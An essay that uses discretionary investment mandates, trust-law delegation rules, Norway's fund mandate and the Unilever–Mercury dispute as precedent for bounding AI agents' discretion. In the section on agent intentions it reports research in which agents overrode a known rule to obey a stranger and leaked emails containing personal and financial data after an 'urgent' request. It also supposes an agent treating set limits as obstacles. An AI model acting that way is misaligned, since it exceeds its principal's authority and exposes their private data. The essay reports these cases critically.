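# Discretionary investment mandates as a precedent for bounding the discretion of AI agents

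## How money is managed under a written mandate

A discretionary investment mandate lets a professional manager buy and sell investments for a client, within written terms, without asking about each trade. The terms set out what the money is for, which assets the manager may hold, how much risk the client will accept and how the client will judge the results. Pension funds, charities, universities and wealthy families invest this way, and automated online services now offer a version of it to people with smaller savings.

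In law and economics, the client who delegates is called the principal, and the manager who acts for the client is called the agent. Discretion is the authority to choose among permitted actions without asking the principal about each one. This arrangement has some relevance outside finance, because people now give loosely specified work to AI software and need to limit what it may do on their behalf. Investment clients have faced a similar problem for decades, and courts and legislatures have had time to examine and revise their solutions.

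### Execution-only, advisory and discretionary service

Suppose four trustees look after a scholarship fund. A trustee legally holds property for the benefit of others. The fund owns £3 million of shares and bonds and pays out £100,000 in grants every September. The trustees could use an investment firm in one of three ways.

With an execution-only service, the trustees make every decision. If they decide to sell a government bond and buy shares in a water company, a broker carries out the order without offering an opinion on it. With an advisory service, a professional studies the fund and recommends the switch, but the trustees must agree before it happens, which can cause delays if some of them are away or want more time to think. With a discretionary service, the manager makes the switch without asking the trustees first, and they read about it in the next quarterly report.

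The boundary between advice and discretion has legal consequences. In England and Wales, trustees who delegate their investment discretion must first write down a policy for the manager to follow. Trustees who take advice and then decide for themselves need not, according to the Lord Chancellor's Department's notes on the *Trustee Act 2000*. The boundary is less clear in practice. Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, pointed out that a trustee who routinely follows an adviser's recommendations has in reality delegated the choice of investments, even though the trustee still approves every decision.

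### The parties and the documents

The manager chooses the investments but normally does not hold them. A separate institution called the custodian, often a bank, holds the client's assets and keeps its own record of them. When the manager buys shares, the custodian pays for them from the client's account, takes delivery and records them. The client therefore has a second set of figures that the manager did not write. *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010), published by the CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, offers sample wording for such arrangements. In one of its samples, the custodian bank gives the client an independent account of all positions every month. English trust law does not require this separation, and the *Trustee Act 2000* allows trustees to appoint the same firm as both manager and custodian.

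Many larger clients also hire a consultant, who helps them draft their policy, compare managers and monitor the ones they choose. The consultant has no authority to trade.

Three documents govern the relationship between a client and its managers. The investment policy statement is the client's own document and covers its purposes, tolerance for risk, permitted assets, division of responsibilities and timetable for review. It may apply to several managers at once. The investment management agreement is a contract in which the client appoints one manager, grants the authority to trade and settles matters such as fees and reporting. The investment guidelines, usually part of that contract, turn the client's general policy into objectives and limits for one portfolio. The mandate itself consists of the agreement and its guidelines.

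For the scholarship fund, the policy statement might record that the trustees need £100,000 in cash each September and could not tolerate losing a fifth of the fund in a year. A bond manager's guidelines might permit only bonds issued by governments and highly rated companies, and require at least £120,000 of them to mature before September. A second manager, who runs the fund's shares, would receive quite different guidelines based on the same policy.

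The CFA Institute's samples show how a client can keep the layers consistent. Each management contract incorporates its own guidelines, and each firm receives a copy of the policy statement and accepts its contents in writing. The fund's asset allocation can go in an appendix, so that the client can revise it without approving a whole new statement. The Institute was wary of templates, saying that they almost always leave out something important to the particular investor.

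### From drafting to dismissal

Before any trading begins, the trustees work out what the fund has to pay for and when, and write the policy statement. They then compare several managers on their staff, methods, record and fees, sometimes with a consultant's help. The manager they prefer also asks them questions, because it must know enough about the fund to judge which investments suit it. Both sides negotiate and sign the agreement and the guidelines. The custodian opens an account, the trustees move the assets into it, and the manager receives authority to give the custodian instructions.

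After that the work becomes routine. The manager trades and sends reports, the custodian keeps its own record, and the trustees or their staff compare the two. In the CFA Institute's sample wording, the investment committee sets aside part of every quarterly meeting to reconsider the policy statement, and the chief investment officer reports there on each firm the client employs. According to the Institute, agreeing on a policy early gives people something other than their instincts to follow when markets are in turmoil.

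The mandate ends when either side gives notice or the agreement expires, and the manager then loses the authority to trade. Because the custodian holds the assets, the trustees can put them under a new manager without first recovering them from the old one.

### How trust law came to permit delegation

For a long time, trustees broke the law if they handed over their investment decisions in this way, unless the document that created the trust allowed it. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the common law, stated in its Restatement (Second) of Trusts of 1959 that trustees could not properly give anyone else the power to select investments. Similarly, English trustees could not collectively delegate the choice of investments, or the decision to sell or let trust property, without express authority.

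Langbein found most of the possible justifications for a rule against delegation weak. The best is that a trustee may not resign without a court's permission, and a trustee who could delegate the entire job could install a replacement by calling the replacement an agent. That is a good reason to forbid delegating the entire job, but it has no bearing on whether a trustee should hire a specialist for one function. The person who set up the trust may also have wanted this particular trustee's judgement, but Langbein thought this practically unknown where investments are concerned, because investment professionals are easy to replace. The rule should also have stopped trusts from paying twice for the same service, but it tended to have the opposite effect, because trustees paid advisers and then charged for making the decision as a formality.

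The older law also let a trustee delegate "ministerial" tasks but required the trustee to perform "discretionary" ones in person. Nobody managed to define the boundary between the two. Langbein quoted William Cary and Craig Bright, who had observed that even the most menial task involves some discretion.

American legislators and law reformers had been relaxing the rule in stages since the 1960s. A 1964 uniform act let trustees employ agents for discretionary work, but only 16 states, mostly small ones, adopted it. A 1972 uniform act let the boards of charitable institutions delegate investment, and 34 states adopted it. In 1974 Congress allowed delegation to investment managers in ERISA, the federal pension statute, which by the early 1990s governed about $1.5 trillion in plan assets. The American Law Institute abandoned its own version of the rule in 1992, and the Uniform Prudent Investor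 Act followed in 1994 as a model for state legislatures.

Section 9 of that Act sets the conditions for delegation. In the version that Rhode Island enacted, *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1996), a trustee may delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate in the circumstances. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, in setting the scope and terms of the delegation so that they fit the trust's purposes, and in periodically reviewing what the agent does. A trustee who meets these conditions is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms, and submits to the state's courts by accepting the work. Section 9 does not require the terms to be in writing, although a trustee without a written record would have a hard time proving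 them. For institutional funds, the Maine Legislature's *Delegation of management and investment functions* (2009) has very similar conditions on selecting the agent and setting the terms.

The *Trustee Act 2000* implemented recommendations from the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales. According to the Lord Chancellor's Department, the Commission feared that the ban on delegation might be pushing trustees to commit breaches of trust in order to run their trusts well. It proposed letting trustees delegate the administration of the property but not decisions about who receives it. Charities needed an adjusted version of this rule, which separates raising income from carrying out the charitable purpose. The scholarship trustees may therefore let a manager choose the shares, but this Act does not allow them to delegate the choice of students.

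Under section 15 of the *Trustee Act 2000*, trustees may authorise an agent to manage investments only under an agreement that is in writing or evidenced in writing. They must first prepare a written policy statement with guidance on how the agent should exercise these functions, and they must frame that guidance with a view to the best interests of the trust. The agreement must include a term that the agent will secure compliance with the policy statement, or with any later version that replaces it. The trustees can therefore change their policy as circumstances change, and the manager is contractually bound by the new version.

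Section 22 of the *Trustee Act 2000*, which remains in force without outstanding amendments, requires trustees to keep the arrangement and its operation under review for as long as the manager acts for the trust. They must consider intervening when circumstances call for it, and must intervene if they conclude that they should, by giving directions or revoking the manager's authority. They must also assess whether the manager is complying with the policy statement and whether the statement needs revision. The official notes to Northern Ireland's parallel law, the *Trustee Act (Northern Ireland) 2001*, give examples of when to intervene: the agent is doing the job ineffectively, or there are signs that the agent is no longer suitable.

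The document itself provides less of the protection than the emphasis on writing might suggest. The policy statement need not take any particular form, and under section 24 an appointment that breaks these rules remains valid, so a manager without a proper policy statement still has authority to trade. The trustees, however, are liable for breach of trust. Under section 23, they are not liable for the manager's mistakes if they took proper care in making the appointment and later reviewing it. Trustees of occupational pension schemes cannot use these provisions to delegate investment and work under separate legislation.

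Both countries replaced a ban on delegation with a procedure for it, which changed what lawyers argue about after a bad investment. Langbein noted that under the old rule they argued over whether the trustee had exercised a judgement independent of the adviser's. They can now argue over the far more useful question of whether the trustee chose, instructed and monitored the agent with care.

### AI agents and open-ended delegation

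An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step direction. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a 2026 preprint by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, contrasts AI agents with earlier software, which performed whatever operation the user specified. The user of an AI agent states a goal, and the agent breaks it into subtasks, picks its tools and adjusts to what it finds. In the paper's example, someone asks for a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and for the dentist's appointment to be moved if it clashes. Open-ended delegation means handing over a goal or a whole area of responsibility and letting the agent choose the tasks. For instance, the scholarship fund's secretary might put an AI agent in charge of applicants' enquiries for the summer.

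The secretary cannot list in advance what that will involve. An applicant may ask for two extra days, a school may offer to send its references in bulk if the fund registers on its website, or a parent may demand to know why the fund turned a child down. Any reply may commit the fund to something, and people outside will rely on it. The secretary could approve every message, but that amounts to an advisory service and carries the risk of approving out of habit. Without any review, the fund is exposed to whatever the software does. The secretary needs a way to define acceptable choices before knowing what the choices will be. Trustees attempt much the same thing when they write guidelines for a manager whose trades they cannot predict.

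The literature connecting AI with investment delegation appears to be small and recent. The closest comparison is Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, a 2026 law review piece on whether trustees may delegate investment to AI under section 9. He concludes that they probably can, because the Act does not define "agent", he finds no statute that rules AI out, and courts applying the Act have looked much more at how carefully the trustee delegated than at who did the work. He says trustees would have to specify which functions to automate, which assets the system may use and how much risk it may take, keep material decisions for themselves, and review updates to the model as well as returns. He concedes that an opaque system makes careful selection harder to demonstrate. Section 9 also places a duty of care on the agent and brings the agent before the state's courts, which I think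 is a bigger difficulty than his argument allows for. Software cannot owe a duty or answer to a court, so the firm that supplies it would presumably have to be the agent in law. Palkowski writes about AI that invests trust money, so his article leaves open whether a mandate could work for the secretary's summer correspondence.

Comparisons between AI agents and agency law in general are older. Cheong and colleagues cite examples from 2019 onwards but are sceptical of the comparison. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. They also doubt that AI agents can fulfil fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that bind a human manager in situations the contract doesn't cover, and point out that an AI agent has no assets or reputation to lose. Someone could copy a good set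 of investment guidelines almost line for line into instructions for an AI agent, but there would still be no manager to dismiss in disgrace or take to court.

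## What a client hands over when granting discretion

Many clients who grant discretion state their ends so loosely that the manager has to work out what those ends are in practice before choosing any investments. This can affect the client more than any single trade. Cheong and colleagues describe a division of labour between a person and an AI agent in which the human specifies the ends and the system chooses the means. People often describe investment mandates in the same way, with the client deciding what the money is for and the manager deciding how to invest it, and this is accurate enough for some mandates.

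### Weak and strong discretion

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut because it exists only as an area left open by surrounding restrictions. One can therefore always ask which restrictions apply and who set them. A bond manager may be free under the guidelines to buy any highly rated bond, but the tax authority gives the manager no choice about reporting the interest.

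Dworkin says an official has weak discretion if applying the standard he has been given takes judgement. In his example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant may struggle to tell who they are, but the order sets a standard and he can get it wrong. Dworkin also calls discretion weak if it only means that nobody else has the authority to reverse a decision, as with some of an umpire's calls in baseball. An official has strong discretion on a point if the person in authority has set no standard for it. If the lieutenant had told the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant might still have chosen stupidly or spitefully, but he would not have disobeyed the order.

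A manager's decisions can involve all of these. Suppose the scholarship fund's guidelines require the bond manager to avoid companies in financial difficulty. The manager must judge which companies those are, and can judge badly. Once the manager sells a bond, the buyer owns it, so the decision has something like the finality of an umpire's call, although the trustees can still order the manager to buy the bond back at its current price. Now suppose two bonds have the same rating, yield and maturity date, and the guidelines don't favour either. The manager then seems to have strong discretion in choosing between them.

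That depends on whether the guidelines are the only standards that apply. Dworkin rejected the view that judges are free to make new law when no legal rule settles a case. He thought judges are still bound by principles, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. A fund's purpose could bind its manager in the same way. If the fund trains cancer nurses and one of the two bonds comes from a tobacco company, the trustees could reasonably complain that the manager should have noticed a difference.

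### Adopting the client's ends

Laby (2008), in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, developed a similar idea for fiduciaries. He argued that they have a core obligation, which nobody can waive, to adopt the principal's ends as their own and promote them. Some lawyers treat fiduciary duties as default terms that fill gaps in an incomplete contract, and think the parties should be free to bargain them away. Laby replied that even the most contract-minded courts and legislatures preserve the core obligation.

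He contrasted fiduciary service with discrete tasks such as repairing or paving. A repairer hasn't done the job if the boiler still doesn't work, but a lawyer can lose many cases and still have served each client properly. This is because the lawyer's service consists of a long series of judgements, and courts ask only whether they fell within a reasonable range. Likewise, a manager whose portfolio falls in a bad year may still have served the client properly.

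The duty also affects how a fiduciary should read instructions. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Laby cites in support, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal would want, given the facts the agent knows when acting. Suppose the scholarship trustees, whose guidelines call for bonds that mature before September, mention in spring that they are moving the grants to July. A manager who kept bonds that mature in August would still comply with the guidelines but leave the fund short of cash in July. The rule requires the manager to take the new date into account, or at least ask about it, so the trustees don't have to foresee every such gap when they write the guidelines.

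Laby notes, though only in a footnote, that a fiduciary who reads instructions for their purpose may decide that some detailed ones are unimportant, or are accidental obstacles to the client's main goal, and ignore them. He gives this as a reason why very detailed agreements are sometimes undesirable. For a mandate, it looks more like a reason to specify which instructions the manager may interpret. A client who forbids the manager to put more than 5% of the fund into one company usually wants that limit obeyed even when the manager is certain that exceeding it would be profitable. An AI agent that treated such a limit as an accidental obstacle would be more worrying than a manager who did.

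Adopting someone's ends also means more than producing a good result for them. Laby describes a 1982 Kentucky case about two partners, John Marsh and Tom Gentry, who bought and sold racehorses. Gentry secretly used a third person to bid for one of their horses, Champagne Woman, at a sale. The other bidding stopped at $60,000 and Gentry's bidder paid $135,000, so judged by price alone, Marsh appeared to do better than if Gentry had not bid. The court still refused to uphold the sale, because Marsh had a right to know who was buying.

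The philosophical basis for this is Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. Perfect duties are narrow and mostly forbid things, while imperfect duties are open-ended and require a person to adopt a policy of pursuing some end. A mandate's limits resemble perfect duties, and its objectives resemble imperfect ones. Kant also thought that external sanctions cannot enforce a duty to adopt an end and that people have to impose it on themselves, which is a problem for a theory of law. Laby points out that courts do examine a fiduciary's motives. But courts have to infer those motives, and a clever manager with bad ones may leave little evidence of them.

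### "Preserve the family's wealth"

The manager's duty to adopt the client's goals does not help much if the client hasn't stated them clearly. Suppose a couple sell their business and give a manager £10 million with the instruction to preserve the family's wealth. The manager puts all of it into a 20-year government bond that pays 4%, or £400,000 a year. Soon afterwards market interest rates rise to 6%, and the bond's price falls to about £7.7 million because buyers can get a better return elsewhere.

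If wealth means income, the manager has preserved it, since the £400,000 still arrives every year. If it means the nominal value of the portfolio, the family has lost £2.3 million on paper, although it will get the full £10 million back if it waits 20 years. If it means purchasing power, even that repayment is a loss, because with inflation at 3% a year, £10 million in 20 years will buy only what about £5.5 million buys today. The portfolio would have to grow to about £18.1 million to keep up with inflation. A manager aiming for that would probably buy a lot of shares. Shares can lose a third of their value in a bad year, so they would be a poor choice for a client who wanted the nominal value kept intact.

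These are different ends, and the manager must choose one before it can sensibly compare investments. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this kind of reasoning specification. A person replaces a vague end with a more definite one, and achieving the definite end counts as achieving the vague one. He presents it as an alternative to deducing an answer from a rule and to finding means for a fixed end. Specification is possible because people's initial ends need not be absolute. For example, a couple who want to preserve their wealth don't usually mean that they would refuse to pay for an operation.

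One specification of an end may be as good as another, which would make the choice between them arbitrary. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson noted that a person's other ends bear on how best to specify any one of them, and that these ends may conflict. He looked to Aristotle's account of practical wisdom for a way to avoid arbitrary choices. In the couple's case, it matters whether they plan to live on the money, whether they want to leave it to their children and whether they have other savings. Knowing all this lets a manager specify the end quite well instead of guessing from the size of the account alone.

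Often the manager only needs to find out what the couple meant, and a phone call is enough to settle it. But perhaps the wife wants the children to inherit as much as the couple have now, in real terms, while the husband wants £400,000 a year to live on. They could both sign the instruction because it was vague. In that case they had no definite shared intention for the manager to discover, and if it chose a portfolio without asking, it would quietly decide the matter between them.

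A mandate therefore lets the manager choose the means and decide whatever the client has left unspecified about the ends. The client can narrow this discretion, for instance by setting a target for growth above inflation. The manager still has no authority to replace the client's end with another. It may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the money would do more good in a malaria charity, but giving the money away would not preserve the family's wealth under any interpretation of that goal.

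### From a single trade to "look after my affairs"

Delegations vary in how much of this work they pass on. The table gives some examples, starting with the narrowest.

| Instruction | What the client has decided | What the delegate decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 1,000 shares in the water company today for at least £4 each | The asset, the quantity, the day and the lowest price | When during the day to sell, and where |
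| Move £500,000 from shares into government bonds this month | The switch and its size | Which shares to sell, which bonds to buy and when |
| Run our bond portfolio under these guidelines | The objective, the limits and the type of asset | Every holding |
| Preserve the family's wealth | A general aim and the sum of money | What the aim means, the mix of assets and every holding |
| Look after my affairs | Very little beyond the choice of delegate | Which aims matter, how to rank them and what to do about each |

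Under a specialist bond mandate, the manager decides almost entirely how to pursue the client's goal. Under a mandate over a family's whole fortune, the manager can also be left to specify the goal. Discretionary mandates normally don't go as far as "look after my affairs", and English trust law enforces a version of this limit by letting trustees delegate investment but not the choice of who benefits. Even a typical power of attorney, in the New York wording that Laby quotes, covers only certain matters, though within them it lets someone do whatever the principal could do in person.

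The number of decisions is a poor guide to how much a client has delegated. A bond manager may make 2,000 trades a year without having to ask what the money is for, while a nephew who looks after his aunt's affairs may decide in one afternoon whether she keeps her house.

Cheong and colleagues' scale of delegation runs from static web pages, with no delegation, through digital platforms and AI agents to human agents such as lawyers and employees, with full delegation. It ranks types of delegate, but a user could give the same AI agent any of the instructions in the table. An agent booking a flight that lands before a recital mostly has to choose the means. An agent handling the scholarship fund's letters for a summer would deal with little money, but it would have to decide how to treat an applicant fairly who missed the deadline because of a bereavement, which the trustees may never have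 discussed.

### Shared intention and acting by proxy

A client and manager who understand each other well may seem to be doing something together. The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Shared Intention* (1993) gives the best-known conditions for this. Two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it together. Each must also intend that this come about through both people's intentions and through subplans that mesh, so that both people's detailed plans can be carried out together. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If one person intends to paint the whole house red, the other intends to paint it all blue, and neither will change plans, they don't share an intention to paint it together.

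A client and a manager can meet these conditions while they draft and review a mandate. The scholarship trustees intend to run the fund with the manager's help, and the manager intends to help them. Their plans mesh if cash is available when the grants fall due. Both sides also know about the arrangement.

Bratman's conditions for shared intention fit the trading itself badly. When the manager sells one bond and buys another, the trustees have no plans about either bond and won't learn of the trade until the quarterly report. The mandate can also work without shared intention. If every trustee resigned, the manager could keep trading for successors it had never met until they decided otherwise. Finally, Bratman's conditions are the same for both parties, whereas a mandate gives one party authority over the other's money.

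Ludwig's account of proxy agency suits the mandate better. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) asks how one person's act can count as another's, as when a company makes an announcement through a spokesperson. For Ludwig, the principal must authorise the proxy, and only certain acts within certain constraints count. The people on the other side of the transaction must also accept the arrangement. He calls the proxy's position a status role, because a person can perform its function only if the parties collectively accept that the person has that role. A custodian that had never heard of the manager would refuse its instructions, however well drafted the mandate was.

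In his own investment example, he gives someone a power of attorney to invest his assets as she thinks best, and he counts as buying and selling stocks when she trades. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy the particular stocks she picks. This seems right for a discretionary mandate, and it explains how the trustees can own the results of a trade they knew nothing about.

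Ludwig distinguishes a proxy from a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's property. If the guardian sells a house on the child's behalf, people don't say that the child sold it, because the child authorised nothing. The guardian must still look after the child's interests. Conversely, a disloyal manager's trades may bind the client as long as they fall within the manager's authority. A good mandate needs both authorisation, which makes the manager's acts count as the client's, and a duty to adopt the client's ends, which governs how the manager should use that authority.

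### Whether the agent needs intentions of its own

In Ludwig's account, a proxy has a status role and must accept that role and act intentionally in it. The philosopher Garcia-Godinez likewise bases the responsibility of principals and proxies on their contributions to an intentional collective act. If AI agents have no intentions, it is unclear how they could be proxies in this sense.

They could still have a more modest status. On Ludwig's account, an object such as a royal seal can have a function that depends on collective acceptance. An AI agent's emails might commit the scholarship fund as a seal commits a king, because the fund and its applicants treat them as the fund's own messages. The agent would need no intentions for that. But unlike a seal, an AI agent chooses what to write, and the comparison leaves out that choice, which a mandate exists to control.

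If the aim is to control conduct, it may be enough to ask what an intention does. In Bratman's theory of planning, an intention persists over time and rules out options that conflict with it. Software could have an internal state that does this, whether or not it has a mind. It is harder to tell whether that state reliably controls what the software does. Cheong and colleagues recount a case from research by Shapira and others (2026) in which an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request concerning files, but carried it out anyway. Agents in the same research disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after a stranger described the request as urgent. An agent that can state the right rule and then ignore it has either no intention in Bratman's sense or a very weak one.

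The answer also varies between the parts of a mandate. A bank can enforce a spending cap on an AI agent that has no intentions. To read an instruction for its purpose, the agent must keep track of that purpose and act on it. Loyalty demands the most because it concerns the reasons behind a decision, as Gentry learned. It is doubtful that present software can be loyal in that sense, and the firms that build and run it may have commercial motives of their own.

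### A mandate that the agent must translate

Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, gives the mandate a formal place in a theory of AI agents. He works at Wyrde AI and is mainly interested in personal assistants that run all day and act without being asked. In one of his examples, an assistant receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The warning should probably come first, unless the messages say that a child is on the way to hospital. The assistant has to decide whether and when to act, and whether to ask, wait or stay silent, which he calls the activation problem. A discretionary manager faces a version of this problem whenever it decides not to trade.

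Dias Ferreira defines a mandate as an authorisation that sets out what an agent may do on behalf of a principal, who can revoke it. It covers the goal, scope, boundaries and responsibilities. An agent with a mandate is delegated and answers to the principal, while one without a mandate is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from someone else. He calls the arrangement symbiotic if the mandate stands over time and the agent keeps following the principal's situation and adapting to that person within authorised bounds.

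He writes the agent's state at time t as S_t = (K_t, I_t, M_t, φ_t, ρ_t), where the terms are, in order, its picture of the situation, its intentions, its memory, its constraints and a profile of what tends to matter, including what this user values, fears and finds intrusive. The mandate, J_t, sits outside this state and shapes the agent's intentions, constraints and profile, so the agent has to translate the mandate into them before acting on it. The agent may learn new habits only within authorised bounds, and its constraints change only with explicit approval. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority to act for the principal, which is separate from shutting the software down. Different parties may hold these two powers, as when a customer holds the mandate and a vendor runs the system.

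In this theory "intentions" are items in the agent's state that organise its behaviour, so we don't first have to settle whether software really intends anything. The work is purely theoretical. It also leaves open how an agent should compute the translation, which is the step that specifies the ends. An agent with the couple's instruction in its mandate might form the intention to keep the portfolio's market value above £10 million. All its later choices could fit that intention and respect every constraint while inflation eroded what the wife wanted to leave to her children. Dias Ferreira proposes to measure how far an agent's behaviour departs from its mandate, but a mandate as vague as the couple's provides very little to measure against. The couple would have to see how the agent had interpreted their instruction, as well as what it had bought, to notice the problem in time.

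## Objectives and benchmarks

The couple who wanted to preserve their wealth could not tell whether their manager had succeeded, because they had never agreed on what would count as success. Institutional clients try to avoid this by setting measurable objectives for the money before anyone invests it. They settle on a target return, an acceptable level of risk, a period over which to judge the results, and a benchmark, which is an index or reference portfolio to compare the results with.

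### From a purpose to a benchmark

The scholarship trustees could start with their grants, which take £100,000 a year, or 3.3%, from a £3 million fund. If they expect inflation of 2.5% and costs of 0.5%, the investments must return about 6.3% a year for the grants to keep their real value. If they also expect 8% a year from shares and 4% from bonds, a portfolio with 60% in shares should return 6.4%, which is just enough.

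The trustees also said they could not tolerate losing a fifth of the fund in a year. If shares fell by a third and bonds held their value, a portfolio with 60% in shares would lose exactly a fifth. So roughly 60% in shares is both the minimum the trustees need and the maximum they can tolerate. To pay £150,000 in grants, they would need a return of about 8%, which only a portfolio entirely in shares would offer. They would have to give up either the larger grants or the limit on losses, and it is better to discover this when planning than during a crash.

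The time horizon depends on how long the client can wait. In one CFA Institute sample clause, a foundation aims for a return of at least 5% a year above inflation, measured over rolling 12-quarter periods. Another allows five years for property and private equity, which are hard to sell and value. The Institute also pointed out that ordinary volatility may not matter much to an institution until losses are large enough to derail the whole programme.

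The trustees could use a benchmark made up of 60% a global share index and 40% a bond index. They could closely match it with cheap index funds, so it represents what they would have had without paying for a manager's judgement. The CFA Institute's sample wording requires a benchmark to be investable, definable in advance, representative of the assets and readily measured. The trustees' 6.3% target is not investable, because nobody sells an asset that reliably returns 6.3%. In a year when shares and bonds both fall, every manager misses that target, so the trustees learn nothing about their own manager. If the benchmark lost 10% and the manager lost 8%, they know that their own decision to hold shares caused the loss and that the manager reduced it.

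### Tracking error

Tracking error measures how much a portfolio's results vary around its benchmark's. For each period t, subtract the benchmark's return from the portfolio's return to get the difference d_t. If the average difference over n periods is d̄, then

TE = √[ Σ (d_t − d̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Analysts usually annualize a monthly tracking error by multiplying it by √12. A manager who trailed the benchmark by exactly 0.2 percentage points every month would have a tracking error of zero but would fall behind by about 2.4 points a year, so clients also need to look at the average difference in returns.

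This formula is backward-looking, but a limit in a mandate usually applies to expected tracking error, which is estimated from the current holdings using a risk model. Expected tracking error is √(a′Va), where a is the list of differences between the portfolio's weights and the benchmark's, and V is the matrix of the assets' estimated variances and covariances. Suppose the scholarship fund's manager holds 70% in shares instead of the benchmark's 60%, and the gap between share and bond returns has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points a year. The expected tracking error from that decision alone is 1.6 percentage points.

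The client can use the tracking error to estimate how often to expect a bad year. Suppose a manager expects to beat the benchmark by 1 point a year with a tracking error of 3 points. To end a year more than 3 points behind the benchmark, the manager must land more than 4 points, or 1.33 standard deviations, below the expected result. Under a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 9%. A client who wants a chance nearer 1% needs a tracking error of about 1.7 points and a manager who can still beat the benchmark by 1 point with much smaller bets. Markets produce extreme results more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the true chances are probably higher.

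### Norway's published mandate

Norway invests its surplus petroleum revenue abroad through the Government Pension Fund Global, which held NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025. According to the Ministry of Finance's white paper to parliament, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the fund should help pay for pensions and support long-term thinking about petroleum revenue, "so that the petroleum wealth benefits both current and future generations".

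The ministry gives the manager a much narrower objective. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), as amended in November 2025, requires the central bank, Norges Bank, to seek, within the ministry's limits, the highest possible return after costs, measured in the fund's basket of currencies. The clause doesn't mention pensions or future generations, and it sets neither a target return nor an amount by which to beat the benchmark.

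The manager learns the fund's purpose mainly from the benchmark, which is 70% shares and 30% bonds. Parliament endorsed the 70% allocation to shares, and the ministry treats that endorsement as the country's statement of how much risk it will accept. The fund can hold so many shares because it invests for the long term and has no large payments that would force it to sell in a slump. About 97% of its value comes from the money paid in and the benchmark's return, so the politicians who chose the benchmark have affected the result far more than the manager has.

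The ministry takes the benchmark's shares from the FTSE Global All Cap index, but multiplies the market value of developed European countries other than Norway by 2.5, and that of every other region except the United States and Canada by 1.5. The bond portion is 70% government bonds and 30% corporate bonds. If the benchmark's share of equities is more than two percentage points from 70% at the end of a month, the ministry's rules trigger a rebalancing. The benchmark also leaves out companies that the fund is barred from owning, so the bank doesn't appear to be betting against them.

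Norges Bank must aim to keep the fund's expected tracking error, which the ministry calls expected relative volatility, at or below 1.25 percentage points. The limit was 1 point until 2016, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, and in 2026 the ministry decided to leave it at 1.25. Norges Bank Investment Management, the unit of the central bank that runs the fund, explains on its *Risk management* page that the gap between the fund and the benchmark should exceed 1.25 points in only one year out of three. This counts gaps in both directions, so under a normal distribution centred on zero the fund would fall that far behind in about one year out of six. Expected tracking error was only 0.4 points at the end of 2025. The fund returned 15.1% that year, 0.28 points less than its benchmark.

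The manager has some influence over how the client measures its risk. Norges Bank chooses the method for calculating expected tracking error, subject to the ministry's approval. The method relies on past price movements, so a long calm period can lower the estimate even if the manager hasn't sold anything. The ministry therefore requires the bank's board to set further limits for risks that experience suggests this measure captures badly. Under Norges Bank's *Investment Mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, the share portfolio must overlap with its benchmark by at least 60%. The board also capped the fund's expected shortfall against the benchmark, which is the average gap in the worst 2.5% of cases, at 3.75%.

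### Unilever against Merrill Lynch

The trustees of Unilever's British pension fund sued Mercury Asset Management, which ran about £1 billion of the £4 billion fund, over figures very similar to those in the example above. According to The Irish Times' *Pension fund test case in court*, Mercury undertook to beat an agreed benchmark by 1% and not to fall more than 3% below it. The law firm CMS's *Financial services suing fund managers* describes the 1% target as applying over rolling three-year periods. PLANSPONSOR's *Landmark Pension Suit Looms* reports that the trustees read the 3% as a limit for the first year.

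Between January 1997 and March 1998, when the trustees dismissed Mercury, the portfolio fell 10.5% behind its benchmark. Merrill Lynch had bought Mercury in the meantime, and the trustees sued it for £130 million. They claimed that Mercury had failed to supervise the risks in a £600 million portfolio of British shares. They also claimed that it had used the wrong target to set the level of risk, according to PLANSPONSOR's report from the trial, *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit* (2001). The trustees' barrister called the portfolio's manager, Alistair Lennard, a "wild card", according to the NZ Herald. Lennard defended his strategy of investing heavily in a few companies. Merrill Lynch denied negligence, blamed unprecedented market conditions and countersued for £580,000 in unpaid fees.

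If the manager had matched the agreed figures, an expected lead of 1 point a year and a tracking error of 3 points, the chance of falling at least 10.5 points behind in 15 months would have been roughly 1 in 4,000. With a tracking error of 6 points, it would have been about 1 in 25. The portfolio was therefore probably much riskier than agreed, which supports the trustees' complaint. This does not prove negligence, because unprecedented markets could produce a gap that no sensible model would have predicted.

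The two sides could also have understood the 3% differently. A risk specialist told PLANSPONSOR that the 1% was a return target and the 3% was a tracking error, and that many sophisticated investors do not understand such measures. If the 3% was a floor, a manager who ended the year 4 points behind the benchmark had broken the terms. If it was a tracking error, the same manager could expect to do at least that badly about one year in 20 while doing what the client had asked. The contract needed to state which it was, and how to judge a manager who exceeded a one-year tolerance with two years left to reach a three-year target.

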